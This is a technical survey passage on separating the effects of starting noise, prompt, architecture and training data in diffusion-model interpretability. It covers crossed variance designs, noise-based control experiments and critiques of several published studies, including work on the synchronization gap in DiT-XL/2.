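To separate the effects of the prompt and the noise, researchers can run every prompt with every seed. This is a crossed design. If Y is some measurement, such as the share of a head's attention that goes to one corner, its value for prompt p, seed s and repeat r is

Y(p, s, r) = μ + αₛ + βₚ + γₚₛ + εₚₛᵣ

Here μ is the average over all runs. The seed effect αₛ is how far the average for seed s lies from μ, and the prompt effect βₚ is the same for prompt p. The interaction γₚₛ is whatever is particular to that combination of prompt and seed, and the remainder ε is the variation between repeats of the same combination. With P prompts, S seeds and R repeats, the total variation splits exactly into four parts:

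Σ(Y − μ)² = PR·Σαₛ² + SR·Σβₚ² + R·Σγₚₛ² + Σεₚₛᵣ²

Dividing each term on the right by the total gives the share of the variance due to the seed, the prompt, their interaction and the remainder. The same formula works for whole activation vectors, with squared lengths in place of squares.

A made-up example with one run per combination shows how this exposes the confound. The numbers are the share of a head's attention that goes to the bottom-left corner:

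| Prompt | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "a car" | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The seed effects are +0.09 and −0.09, the prompt effects are zero, and the interactions are 0.01 in size. The seed therefore accounts for 99% of the total variation (0.0324 of 0.0328). A researcher who used only seed 0 would have seen values of 0.30 and 0.28 and reported that the head reliably attends to the corner.

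None of the four variance terms contains the network's constant contribution, because something that never changes adds no variance. It is part of the overall average μ, which also contains leftover noise if there are few seeds. In the earlier vector example, the average over P prompts and S seeds has a squared length of

4 + 9/S + 1/P

With 1,000 prompts, the last term is negligible, and the number of seeds decides how far to trust the average:

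| Seeds | Squared length of the average | Share that is leftover noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 69% |
| 3 | 7.0 | 43% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 18% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 2% |

With a deterministic sampler, repeating a run with the same prompt and seed gives the same result apart from rounding. The remainder is practically zero, so one run per combination of prompt and seed is enough, and any variation the seed and prompt effects don't explain is interaction. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the researcher can produce genuine repeats by keeping the prompt and starting noise fixed and redrawing the noise added later.

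Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026) published a decomposition of this kind for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net, in *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* They studied inversion, the recovery of the starting noise from a finished image. They ran 700 prompts with the same ten starting latents, rebuilt each image from its recovered noise, and measured in decibels (dB) how closely it matched the original. The prompt explained 38.9% of the variance in that measurement and the starting latent explained 0.56%.

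The noise still mattered, but its effect depended on the prompt. Zeng and colleagues point out that, with one run per combination, their analysis counts this interaction as part of the remainder. Sampling and inversion were both deterministic, so most of the remaining 60.5% is probably interaction, although rounding errors may contribute where the inversion is unstable. Some prompts worked with nearly every latent and some with hardly any, while others depended heavily on the latent. For "a plant against a wall", one latent scored 8.62 dB, a failure, and another scored 64.50 dB, an almost exact match. No latent was good or bad for all prompts, so these large effects mostly cancel out when each latent's scores are averaged across prompts.

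In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues crossed main subjects with settings but drew ten new latents for each prompt. The subject explained 25.3% of the variance and the setting 3.0%, leaving 71.6% unexplained. Since no latent appears with more than one prompt, these data can't separate a latent's general effect from its effect on one particular prompt.

Several transformer studies have used crossed designs without publishing the full decomposition, including Li and colleagues' work on reliable seeds, *TexTailor*, and Wu, Zeng and Zhang's caching study. The caching study couldn't have revealed a seed's general effect, because it subtracted the average over prompts, which removes both that effect and the network's.

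### Why thousands of tokens can amount to one sample

FLUX.1 uses 4,096 image tokens, so running a thousand prompts with one seed gives about four million activation vectors per layer and step. These vectors all come from a single draw of noise, and recording more heads, layers or steps doesn't add another draw.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for data that come in clusters like this. If each of S seeds provides m tokens, and ρ is the correlation between tokens from the same seed, then the data are worth

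S·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent tokens. With 4,096 tokens and a correlation of only 0.05, one seed is worth about 20 independent tokens. Three seeds are worth about 60, although they provide 12,288. More tokens per seed can't raise the value above 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

How correlated the tokens in one latent are depends on what the researcher is measuring. Each token has its own patch of fine noise, so a single latent provides thousands of nearly independent examples of how an MLP responds to one patch. The coarse noise spans many tokens, so the same latent provides only one example of a layout. The sample size for a claim about where objects appear or where a head attends is therefore the number of seeds.

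Reusing a prompt also makes samples less independent. Jing and colleagues averaged the results from the five seeds for each prompt before doing any statistics, so their sample size was 100 prompts rather than 500 pairs of videos. The average improvement on their main measure of motion quality was 0.0018, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0007 to 0.0042, so they couldn't rule out that the method had no effect. Averaging avoids counting each prompt five times, but if they used the same five seeds for every prompt, the result would still depend on only five draws of noise.

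Token counts in dictionary learning can also mislead, because they don't show how many draws of noise the tokens came from. *D-Scope* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step. Training uses 500,000 prompts and 100,000 updates of 4,096 tokens each, or about 410 million tokens. That total would be the same with 500,000 draws of noise or just one. The number of draws matters a great deal in one-step generation, where pure noise is the only image the network receives. *D-Scope* also sets the scale or starting bias of its autoencoders from only 65,536 tokens, which at 1,024 tokens per image could come from as few as 64 images.

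### Controls that separate noise from network

#### New noise

The simplest control is to repeat the experiment with other seeds. If the pattern disappears, it depended on the original noise. If it persists, it comes from the network or from something else the runs share, such as a prompt template.

The new seeds have to replace all the noise, including any that the sampler injects after the start. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had found that two networks trained on separate sets of face photographs produced nearly the same face from the same noise. The networks had shared both the starting noise and the fresh noise that the sampler injects at every step. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) re-examined this result by varying the two kinds of noise separately over 100 trials, using the same small U-Nets.

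Images from runs that shared the injected noise had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.02 for runs that didn't. When the injected noise was the same, changing the starting noise only lowered the similarity from 0.93 to 0.89. A researcher who redrew only the starting noise would therefore have concluded that noise hardly mattered, even though nearly all the similarity depended on the injected noise. The deterministic samplers typically used with FLUX and SD3 inject no noise, so drawing a new starting latent is enough to avoid sharing noise between runs.

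The original experiment needed shared noise because, to test whether two networks compute the same function, researchers have to give them the same input. But its results don't show that the networks would draw similar faces if each started from different noise.

In a more local test, Ban and colleagues used a detector to find patches of the starting noise that were likely to attract objects, and replaced them with new noise. Their measure of how widely objects scatter rose from 136.0 to 171.8, close to the 170.6 they calculated for boxes placed at random. So in the model they used, most of the clustering came from those patches rather than from a fixed bias in the network.

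#### Shifted or mirrored noise

Moving the noise can show whether a pattern belongs to a position or to the noise there. The layers of a DiT apply the same rule to every image token, and only the position codes distinguish one location from another. Without those codes, rearranging the patches of noise would rearrange the activations in the same way. If Π is the rearrangement, then

h(Πz) = Π h(z)

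Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish (2026) prove the attention part of this rule in *When Geometry Aligns*. Rearranging the queries, keys and values in the same way rearranges the output in that way too.

A researcher could therefore shift the noise sideways, with wrap-around, and measure how similar the new activations are to the old ones, first at the same positions and then after shifting the new activations back. In the worked example, if the network and prompt parts stay in place and the noise part moves, the first similarity is 5/14 (0.36) and the second is 9/14 (0.64). The researcher should subtract the average over tokens before either comparison, because channels with the same value at every position would raise both similarities.

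In a DiT, shifting or mirroring the starting noise should keep each patch intact. FLUX.1 groups the latent into 2 × 2 patches, so the shift has to be a multiple of two positions. A shift of one would regroup the numbers and give every token an input that no token had before. Mirroring should swap whole patches and leave the numbers inside each patch in place.

Khan, Reynaud and Kainz (2024), in *Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise*, shifted the noise in this way in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The objects and the attention maps for the prompt's words moved with it. The evidence is example images, without measurements. The model's U-Net also makes this result more likely, because its convolutions treat all positions alike. Khan and colleagues needed a deterministic sampler because uncontrolled noise at later steps made the results inconsistent.

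Shifting the noise can also fail outright as a test. In *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (2023), shifting the ordinary noise of a stochastic sampler destroyed the structure of 25 test images, while shifting noise extracted with the paper's method caused only minor damage. If a pattern vanishes when the noise moves, it may depend on a particular combination of noise and position, and the test can't attribute it to either one alone.

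Shifting the starting noise would help identify the cause of an attention sink in the bottom-left corner, like the one found in FLUX.1 [dev]. If the sink stays in the corner when the noise moves, the position codes are the likely cause.

#### Negated noise

Reversing the sign of all the noise should reverse any part of the activation that is proportional to it. With the same prompt, the similarity in the worked example becomes (4 − 9 + 1)/14, or −0.29. Jia and colleagues applied this test to finished images, including images from a DiT conditioned on class labels. In their baseline, images of the same class generated from independent noise had an average correlation of 0.26, which fell to 0.00 after they subtracted the class average. That similarity therefore came entirely from what images of the class have in common.

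Negating the starting noise does not reveal effects that depend on the noise's strength rather than its sign. Ban and colleagues made artificial patches by drawing more widely spread noise than usual. With a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, such a patch attracted the object in 90.0% of trials, compared with 44.5% for the best natural patches and 8.5% for ordinary noise. Negating a patch leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so an object could stay in place after negation even though the noise had put it there.

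#### Swapped frequencies

If a pattern comes from the noise, the researcher can then find out which part of the noise it follows by combining the coarse part of one latent with the fine part of another. Cohen et al. and Duan et al. used such tests to show that an image's composition follows the coarse part.

Swapping frequency bands between two real draws of noise is safer than deleting or rewriting a band, because the result is still ordinary Gaussian noise, the kind of input the network had in training. When Cohen and colleagues replaced a large band with frequencies from a picture, or made the inserted signal too strong, the images developed errors in colour and structure. If an activation pattern changes after such an edit, the abnormal input may be the only cause.

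#### Untrained weights

Testing new seeds can show that a pattern comes from the network rather than from a particular starting noise, but not whether training produced it. To check this, researchers can run the same architecture with random weights. If the pattern disappears, it depended on training; otherwise, it comes from the architecture or the inputs.

Studies that used randomised language models as a control have reached conflicting results. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders for trained and randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The interpretability scores were similar, except in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found the opposite with a method that looks for features in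 a model's raw dimensions. None of 175 features passed the threshold in randomly initialised versions of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 did in Mistral. An open-ended search found only one candidate, in Mistral, and the words that activated it had no common meaning.

The methods and criteria differ, but both results fit the idea that random layers pass on structure already in their inputs. *The Signs Were Always There* offers this explanation for its random models' scores of 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. A diffusion transformer's inputs include the starting noise, so a random network would also produce recurring patterns if every run used the same seed. The untrained control therefore needs several seeds too.

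A newly initialised DiT would be a poor control for another reason. Because AdaLN-Zero blocks add nothing to the residual stream before training, it would contain the same embedded noise at every depth. Shuffling the numbers within each trained weight matrix would avoid this and keep the weights at a realistic scale.

Random dictionaries instead test whether the sparse autoencoder adds anything to the activations it describes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained and random dictionaries for the vision model CLIP. Some trained features were clearer than random ones in layers 3 and 9, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. In the language model Gemma, an autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained 43% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one, but it scored nearly as well on a test of single-feature probes (0.669 versus 0.721).

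Most of these controls have published precedents, but few for the internal activations of a text-to-image transformer:

| Control | Result that points to the noise | Result that points to the network | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| new noise | pattern changes with the seed | pattern persists | images from many models; activations of DiT-XL/2, with class and noise changed together |
| shifted noise | pattern moves with the noise | pattern stays in place | images and attention maps, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
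| negated noise | pattern reverses | pattern is unchanged, unless it depends on the strength of the noise | images, including those of a class-conditioned DiT |
| swapped frequencies | pattern follows one of the bands | pattern follows neither | images from SDXL; early previews from four transformers |
| untrained weights | pattern remains but changes with the seed | pattern disappears (training) or remains for all seeds (architecture) | language models |

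Applying the last four to a head or feature inside a text-to-image DiT follows from the argument rather than from an established procedure.

### What published designs control for

A limited search in December 2026 found no study that checks published work on diffusion transformers for this confound, and no control experiment using a DiT with untrained weights. The closest thing to such a check is Emmerling and colleagues' experiment, which used small U-Nets and a stochastic sampler.

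Some experimental designs rule out part of the problem. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), a language model learns to answer questions about the final picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The evaluation includes prompts and noise absent from its training. Accuracy was consistently low when the language model received no activations or those of a different image, so its answers can't come only from something all the runs share. But swapping activations between images changes both the prompt and the noise. Swapping them only between runs with the same prompt would show how much the answers depend on the noise.

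Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) present *DreamReader*, a toolkit for experiments on image generators that logs the random seeds of every run. Readers can use the log to check whether all the runs shared one seed, although logging doesn't correct the problem. In one demonstration, they trained an intervention to add spectacles to images from SDXL Turbo. It worked best in the early blocks for a picture of Simba and in the late blocks for one of Jack Sparrow. Several seeds per prompt would be needed to tell whether that difference comes from the character or from the noise.

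Faramarzi and colleagues (July 2026) show how a very large number of images can come from a small number of independent runs. They reflect a network's hidden states horizontally, vertically or diagonally during training and measure how well the network performs. A reflection is consistent if it applies to all the parts that work together, such as every attention head in a layer, and inconsistent if it applies to only some of them.

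In their main experiment, they fine-tuned the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 500 photographs of cats and dogs, training each of seven versions with three seeds. They generated 500 images from each run at each of ten points during training, 105,000 in total. Having this many images makes each run's score more precise, but each version still has only three independent runs.

One of their measures handles the noise well. For a normal feature map A and the map Ã obtained with a reflection T, it is the average size of

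A − T⁻¹(Ã)

Both maps come from the same noisy input, so the difference between them is due to the reflection. A second measure describes how widely activity spreads across a single map, with no paired map for comparison. Its value also depends on the test images and their noise, so it is only useful for comparing versions tested on the same inputs.

The paper doesn't state whether the seven versions generated their images from the same starting noise, which would make the comparisons between them well controlled. Otherwise, some of the differences in image quality are chance variation between noise samples, though averaging over 500 images reduces this. Applying consistent reflections to half of the training batches gave the best balance of stability and accuracy, a result based mainly on the internal measurements.

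The study's evidence about diffusion transformers is much more limited. Apart from a small test on handwritten digits, it consists of artificial attention patterns, some symmetric and some not. Reflecting the queries, keys and values together produced the correct mirrored pattern, while reflecting only the output of one head distorted it. This illustrates the algebra of attention, but the experiment used neither starting noise nor a trained text-to-image transformer, so it can't show whether a pattern in such a model comes from the noise or the architecture.

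## Whether architecture or training data explains what different networks have in common

A pattern that persists when the starting noise changes can come from either the network's architecture or its training data. Image generators all learn from broadly similar photographs, so two networks may behave alike because they share a design or because any good denoiser has to learn the same facts about photographs.

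### Different networks, the same noise, nearly the same image

In 2023, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reported in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (revised in 2026) that different diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image. The models included many U-Nets and two transformers, DiT and U-ViT. The models also differed in their training procedures, but all used deterministic samplers.

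For each pair of models, the team generated images from 10,000 noise samples and calculated a reproducibility score,

RP = P(SSCD(x₁, x₂) > 0.6)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two models' images from the same noise, and SSCD is a similarity score from a network that detects copied images. If 7,000 of the 10,000 pairs score above 0.6, RP is 0.7. That was the result for the least similar pair among seven models (six U-Nets and U-ViT). The threshold is strict, since images with a similarity of 0.4 already look very much alike.

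The architecture varied and the images mostly didn't, so the training data and the noise seem to determine most of the output. This makes sense because the training loss has a single best solution for any given set of images. If the training images are y₁ to y_N and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the clean image is

D(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · yᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

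This solution is an average of the training images, weighted by how close each one is to the noisy input x. Its formula doesn't include the architecture. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on few images come close to this solution, so they agree, but only because they all copy the training set. With more training images, the agreement fell, then returned once the networks began to produce new images. The team concludes that the networks are then all learning the distribution the training images came from.

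Older kinds of generator, such as GANs, show no such agreement. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) explains that rotating a GAN's input noise leaves its overall distribution of images unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine which noise produces which image.

When Zhang and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 models to fill in missing parts of images, agreement scores stayed high between two U-Nets or two transformers but dropped notably between a U-Net and a transformer. The fill-in method uses the network's derivative (how its output changes with its input) as well as the output itself. They suggest that either this derivative or the unfamiliar inputs caused the drop. Networks that generate the same image may therefore compute it differently, so reproducibility is weak evidence that they share heads, features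 or circuits.

### The same architecture with different data

The CIFAR-10 models were all trained on the same dataset, so comparing them can't show how much the data contribute. Wang and colleagues split a collection of face photographs into two separate halves of 30,000 and trained a convolutional U-Net and a DiT on each. All four networks produced similar faces from the same noise. Faces generated by networks trained on different halves were closer to one another than to the nearest training photographs, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

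Much of the similarity comes from the mean and covariance of the photographs, which are nearly identical in the two halves. The Gaussian model of the noise-to-image map uses only these two statistics of the photographs, and it produced faces that resembled the networks' output. To test the explanation, the team sorted photographs along one of their main patterns of variation and split them into two sets that differed in mean or variance. Networks trained on these sets produced much less similar images, even with the same architecture and starting noise, so the change in the data was responsible.

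Wang and colleagues also calculated how much two linear denoisers disagree when each learns from a limited sample. On average, estimating the covariance from too few images has the same effect as adding noise to the input. This mainly weakens low-variance patterns, which are the fine details, so two networks need more training images to agree on detail than on layout.

For U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces, the theory's ranking of noise samples by expected disagreement had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual ranking, and the actual disagreements were much larger than predicted. A mean and a covariance thus explain a good part of what the networks have in common, but much less of where they differ. Architecture also had some effect, since DiTs agreed with each other more closely than U-Nets did at every training set size.

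### The dispute over locality

The ideal denoiser for a finite training set can only reproduce training images, so a network that generates new images must depart from it. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs of two U-Nets, a DiT and a U-ViT with those of the ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10. The networks' outputs were close to the ideal denoiser's at low and high noise, but at intermediate noise they all differed from it substantially and in much the same way.

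The networks' shared departure from the ideal denoiser seems to involve locality, meaning that each output pixel depends mostly on nearby input pixels. The ideal denoiser compares whole images. In one of the U-Nets, half of an output pixel's sensitivity to the input came from a 3 × 3 patch at very low noise and from a 13 × 13 patch at high noise. Niedoba and colleagues built a denoiser with no trained network, which applies the ideal formula to each patch separately and averages the results where patches overlap. Its output was closer to the networks' output than the ideal denoiser's was.

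One explanation for locality is the network's architecture. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from two properties of convolutions. A convolution combines only neighbouring values (locality), and it applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output (equivariance). With locality alone, each pixel moves towards the training image whose patch at that location best matches the pixel's surroundings. Distant pixels can move towards different training images, so the result can combine parts of several images in a new way. With equivariance as well, the matching patch can come from anywhere in a training image.

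A DiT has no such restriction, because its attention layers can connect any two positions from the first block onwards. Yet the DiT departed from the ideal denoiser in much the same way as the U-Nets. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, therefore attribute locality to the images. They start from the best linear denoiser, which multiplies the noisy image (measured from the average) by

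W = Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance of the training images and I is the identity matrix. Each row of W contains the weights that one output pixel gives to all the input pixels.

An example with two pixels shows the effect. Each pixel has variance 1, as does the noise. If the pixels have a correlation of 0.9, as neighbours in a photograph might, the estimate of one pixel gives a weight of 0.37 to its own noisy value and 0.28 to the other's. With a correlation of 0.1, the weights are 0.50 and 0.03. The calculation uses neither convolution nor distance, so nearby pixels receive more weight only because they are more strongly correlated in photographs.

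Lukoianov and colleagues found almost identical patterns of sensitivity in a U-Net, a DiT and a linear denoiser trained on the same data. The patterns changed with the dataset. On CIFAR-10 they were compact patches, but on CelebA-HQ, a set of centred portraits, they could link distant pixels, such as those in the two eyes. The team also edited a training set so that its pixels had a W-shaped pattern of correlation too faint to see. A model trained on these images then showed a W-shaped pattern of sensitivity.

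This direct intervention on the data shows that locality isn't built into the networks tested. Architecture still matters, because a network must be able to connect distant pixels before it can learn a W. A convolutional network with a small enough receptive field (the input area that can affect one output pixel) would fail regardless of its training images.

An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, put more weight on the architecture. An inductive bias is a tendency of a model to prefer some solutions over others when the training data allow several. To compare the biases of a DiT and a U-Net with equal computation, they measured how much better each denoised its training images than new ones:

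gap(t) = max(PSNR_train(t) − PSNR_test(t), 0)

PSNR measures reconstruction quality in decibels, and a smaller gap means better generalisation. Both networks had small gaps with 100,000 training images, but with 1,000 or 10,000, the DiT's gap was clearly smaller than the other network's.

The two networks also differed internally. An and colleagues calculated the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel, and extracted its eigenvectors. In a U-Net trained on enough data, these were wave-like patterns adapted to the shapes in the image. In a DiT they were sparse and irregular, whether it was trained on 10 images or 100,000. This difference could explain why U-Nets and transformers disagreed when filling in missing parts of images. It is also compatible with the matching sensitivity patterns that Lukoianov and colleagues found, because those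 patterns show only how strongly one output pixel depends on each input pixel, and two networks can match on that measure but have different eigenvectors.

An and colleagues found that as the training set grew from 10 to 100,000 images, each token in the DiTs attended more to its neighbours. The architecture stayed the same, so this supports the view that DiTs learn locality from data. The team then imposed locality by restricting attention in the first six of twelve layers to windows between 3 × 3 and 13 × 13. This reduced the PSNR gap on all six datasets, at every training-set size shown and in both sizes of DiT. FID improved with 10,000 training images but stayed about the same or became slightly worse with 100,000. The windows therefore seem to supply locality that a DiT can learn from enough photographs, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

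### Small architectural changes that alter the images

Small changes to a network's architecture can greatly change what it generates, even when the training data stay the same. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 face photographs and ran them from the same noise. The standard version, which generated fairly realistic new faces, has three pooling layers, each of which widens the receptive field by merging neighbouring positions. A version with four pooling layers mostly copied training photographs, and one with two generated badly distorted faces.

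Other changes altered the images without changing the receptive field. Using fewer channels blurred the faces. Circular padding, which joins opposite edges of the image, removed the cue that a convolutional network uses to locate the borders, and features no longer appeared in their proper places. So neither the dataset nor the size of the receptive field can explain the results on its own.

Levine and Weiss also derived what some simple denoisers can take from their training data:

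| Type of denoiser | What the theorem shows about the generated images |
|---|---|
| linear | they follow a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the data |
| linear, with a bottleneck of size K | they follow a Gaussian with the same mean and only the K strongest patterns of the covariance |
| polynomial of degree d | they depend only on the first 2d moments of the data (averages of products of up to 2d pixel values) |
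| nonlinear, with a bottleneck of h numbers | they lie on an h-dimensional surface |

A linear denoiser can't distinguish two datasets with the same mean and covariance, even if one contains faces and the other random textures. The architecture determines which statistics the model can use, and the data supply their values. Changing either one can change the image, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two explains a single model's output.

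The results on faces and CIFAR-10 seem to conflict, since both times the researchers fixed the data and noise and changed the architecture. The size of the training set probably explains much of the difference. With only 1,000 images, a network is close to the boundary between copying and generalising, and a small change in capacity can switch it from one to the other. Wang and colleagues also found that the location of this boundary depends on the model's capacity and the image resolution.

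The choice of models also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared popular designs, which people use because they generate good images, while Levine and Weiss included designs that work badly. Designs that work well on the same dataset must all approximate the same denoiser, so they tend to agree. The reproducibility score therefore measures how much successful models have in common, but doesn't show that any architecture would give the same result. The evidence about faces is less precise, however, because it consists of example images without a similarity score.

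### The synchronization gap

A recent claim about DiTs goes further and attributes an internal pattern to the architecture itself. Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap*, studied how differences between two runs develop inside the class-conditioned DiT-XL/2. They call the runs replicas and start them from related noise:

z_A = (z + σδ) / √(1 + σ²)

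z_B = (z − σδ) / √(1 + σ²)

Here z and δ are independent draws of Gaussian noise. With σ = 0 the replicas are identical, and with σ = 1 they are independent. Both go through the network together, and in every attention layer each replica can draw on the other. For replica A, the output is

(1 / (1 + g)) · (A_AA · V_A + g · A_AB · V_B)

where A_AA contains A's attention weights on its own tokens, A_AB contains its weights on B's tokens, and V_A and V_B are the value vectors. The coupling strength g is 0 when the replicas run separately and 1 when each gives its partner as much weight as itself.

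In the first experiment, the team coupled 32 pairs of replicas for part of a 100-step run, then let them continue separately, with fresh noise at every step. They estimated how long the coupling had to last for the finished images to be alike. The midpoint of the transition from different to alike images, which they call the speciation time, fell from 63.6 steps at g = 0.1 to 44.2 at g = 1, although the confidence intervals overlap. Coarse structure settled about 40 steps before fine detail under medium and strong coupling.

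The second experiment looked inside the network. The replicas stayed coupled at constant strength and the sampler was deterministic. At each of the 28 layers, the team collected the differences between the replicas' activations and found the directions along which they varied most and least at the first step. They then measured how much of the initial difference remained along each direction at the speciation time:

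λₖ = (squared size of the differences along direction k now) / (squared size at the first step)

The synchronization gap inside the network is the difference in λ between the "trailing" directions, which varied least at the start, and the "leading" directions, which varied most. Without coupling, the two groups stayed close in the early layers. Between about layers 16 and 22 their order reversed, with a large spread between seeds. In roughly the last five layers, the trailing directions kept clearly more of their initial difference than the leading directions did. At g = 0.3 the gap had almost disappeared.

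Albrychiewicz and colleagues call the gap an intrinsic architectural property of DiTs because it exists even when the replicas are uncoupled (g = 0). But this only shows that the artificial coupling didn't create the gap. The network was trained on ImageNet, so the gap may come from what it learned there. The team didn't test untrained weights, a model trained on other images or a different architecture, and they list the reliance on DiT-XL/2 as a limitation.

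Coarse patterns also settle before fine ones in the Gaussian model, so any good denoiser trained on photographs should show the same order, whether or not it is a transformer. The concentration in the last layers is better evidence that architecture plays a role, since the Gaussian model has no layers, but training also shapes the weights in those layers.

That the gap disappears under coupling is weaker evidence than it looks, because coupling pulls the replicas together and can shrink their differences whatever the cause. In the theory, the gap comes mainly from a term proportional to (1 − g)/(1 + g), but at g = 0.3 this factor is still 0.54, down from 1 without coupling.

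The experiment averages over many noise pairs, so the gap doesn't depend on one seed, but the way the team defined the directions could still exaggerate it. Suppose the squared differences at the first step are 4 along a leading direction and 0.5 along a trailing one, and later they are 1 along both. Dividing the later values by the initial ones gives λ values of 0.25 and 2, an eightfold gap, even though the later differences are equal. Choosing the directions from one set of noise pairs and measuring both steps on another would remove the part of this effect that is due to chance. Reporting the squared differences without dividing by their initial size would show how much of the rest comes from the division.

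### Experiments that would separate the two explanations

Two comparisons would decide the matter for any given pattern. Researchers would train different architectures on the same data and run them from the same noise, and they would train one architecture on different data and again use the same noise. For the synchronization gap, the results would mean the following:

| Kept the same | Changed | Result that points to the architecture | Result that points to the data |
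|---|---|---|---|
| data and noise | architecture | the gap disappears or moves to other layers | the gap remains |
| architecture and noise | training data | the gap remains | the gap disappears or changes with the data |

Architecture and training data may both matter, as they did for the faces. An experiment should therefore train every architecture on every dataset, in a crossed design like the one for prompts and seeds within a single model. Each combination also needs several draws of starting noise and several training runs, because the random initial weights can affect the result.

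The datasets must differ in the relevant statistics, not just in their photographs. Two random halves of a face collection have almost the same covariance, so a pattern shared by networks trained on each half could still come from the data. For the synchronization gap, a suitable contrast would be a dataset rescaled so that coarse and fine patterns have equal variance, which in the Gaussian model would make all patterns settle at the same time. If a DiT trained on these images still had a gap in its last layers, the case for the architecture would be much stronger.

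Changing only the architecture is harder. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) calls such controlled comparisons "delicate" and avoids them by using only U-Nets. Two designs with equal computation can have different numbers of parameters or learn at different speeds, so one may still be copying when the other has begun to generalise. Researchers could compare them at the same PSNR gap as well as after the same number of training steps. Internal patterns are also hard to compare between a U-Net and a DiT, because the U-Net's layers work at several resolutions and none corresponds directly to the DiT's last five blocks. The layers of two transformer designs would be easier to match.

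Public text-to-image models can't provide either comparison. FLUX.1, SD3.5 and Qwen-Image differ in architecture, training images, captions and text encoder. They also use different autoencoders, so the same array of noise doesn't mean the same thing in each. When *DifFRACT* found a weaker shift towards the image stream in SD3.5-medium than in FLUX, any of these differences could have caused it. A fair test would need new models with the same autoencoder, text encoder and captions, but they could be small, since the face and CIFAR-10 experiments used images as small as 32 × 32 pixels.

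## When the image's content is fixed, and whether prompt or noise fixes it

When one trained model generates two images with a deterministic sampler and the same settings, any difference between them must come from the prompt or the starting noise. Timing can help to tell which. If the prompt determines a detail, changing the prompt during the run should change that detail up to some point and have little effect afterwards. A detail determined by the noise should vary between seeds even when the prompt stays the same.

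In one sense, a deterministic run fixes the whole image before the first step, but researchers who ask when content is fixed usually mean when it becomes readable or when it becomes committed. Content is readable at a given step if someone can predict it from the activations there. It is committed once changing the prompt or the activations from that step on no longer changes it, which can be long after it becomes readable.

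### Why details left open are the cleanest case

Suppose a researcher runs "a photo of a person" with a hundred seeds, and some images show men and others women. The prompt is the same in every run, so the difference must come from the starting noise. If the person's gender can be predicted from the activations at an early step, the activations must already contain information from the noise. Details named in the prompt are less useful for this test, because "an old man" can be predicted from activations that only carry the words of the prompt.

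How often each outcome occurs still depends on the weights and the prompt. If 90 of 100 seeds give a man for "a photo of a doctor", the noise only determines which ten give a woman.

### How long the prompt can change the picture

A simple model shows why the prompt should lose influence during a run. Suppose that a clean latent can only be +m or −m, which stand for two versions of a picture. In rectified flow, an ideal network that receives the noisy latent zₜ would calculate the log-odds of the first version as

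log-odds = 2(1 − t) · m · zₜ / t² + log(p₊ / p₋)

The first term is the evidence in the latent. The second is how much more likely the prompt makes one version than the other. The prompt's term stays the same throughout the run, while the latent's term usually grows as the noise falls.

For example, let m be 3 and let the run be heading for +m, with a typical latent of zₜ = (1 − t) · m. The researcher now switches to a prompt that makes −m twenty times as likely, which contributes −3.0:

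| Noise level t at the switch | Evidence in the latent | New prompt | Probability of the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −3.0 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 18.0 | −3.0 | over 99.9% |

The new prompt overrides the existing content at t = 0.9 but not at t = 0.5. In a real latent, m is half the distance between the two versions, measured over all its thousands of numbers. Turning day into night changes most of those numbers and adding spectacles changes only a few, so m is larger for the first. With m = 1, the evidence at t = 0.5 is only 2.0, so the new prompt would still override the existing content. Changes that affect the whole picture should therefore become fixed earlier than small ones.

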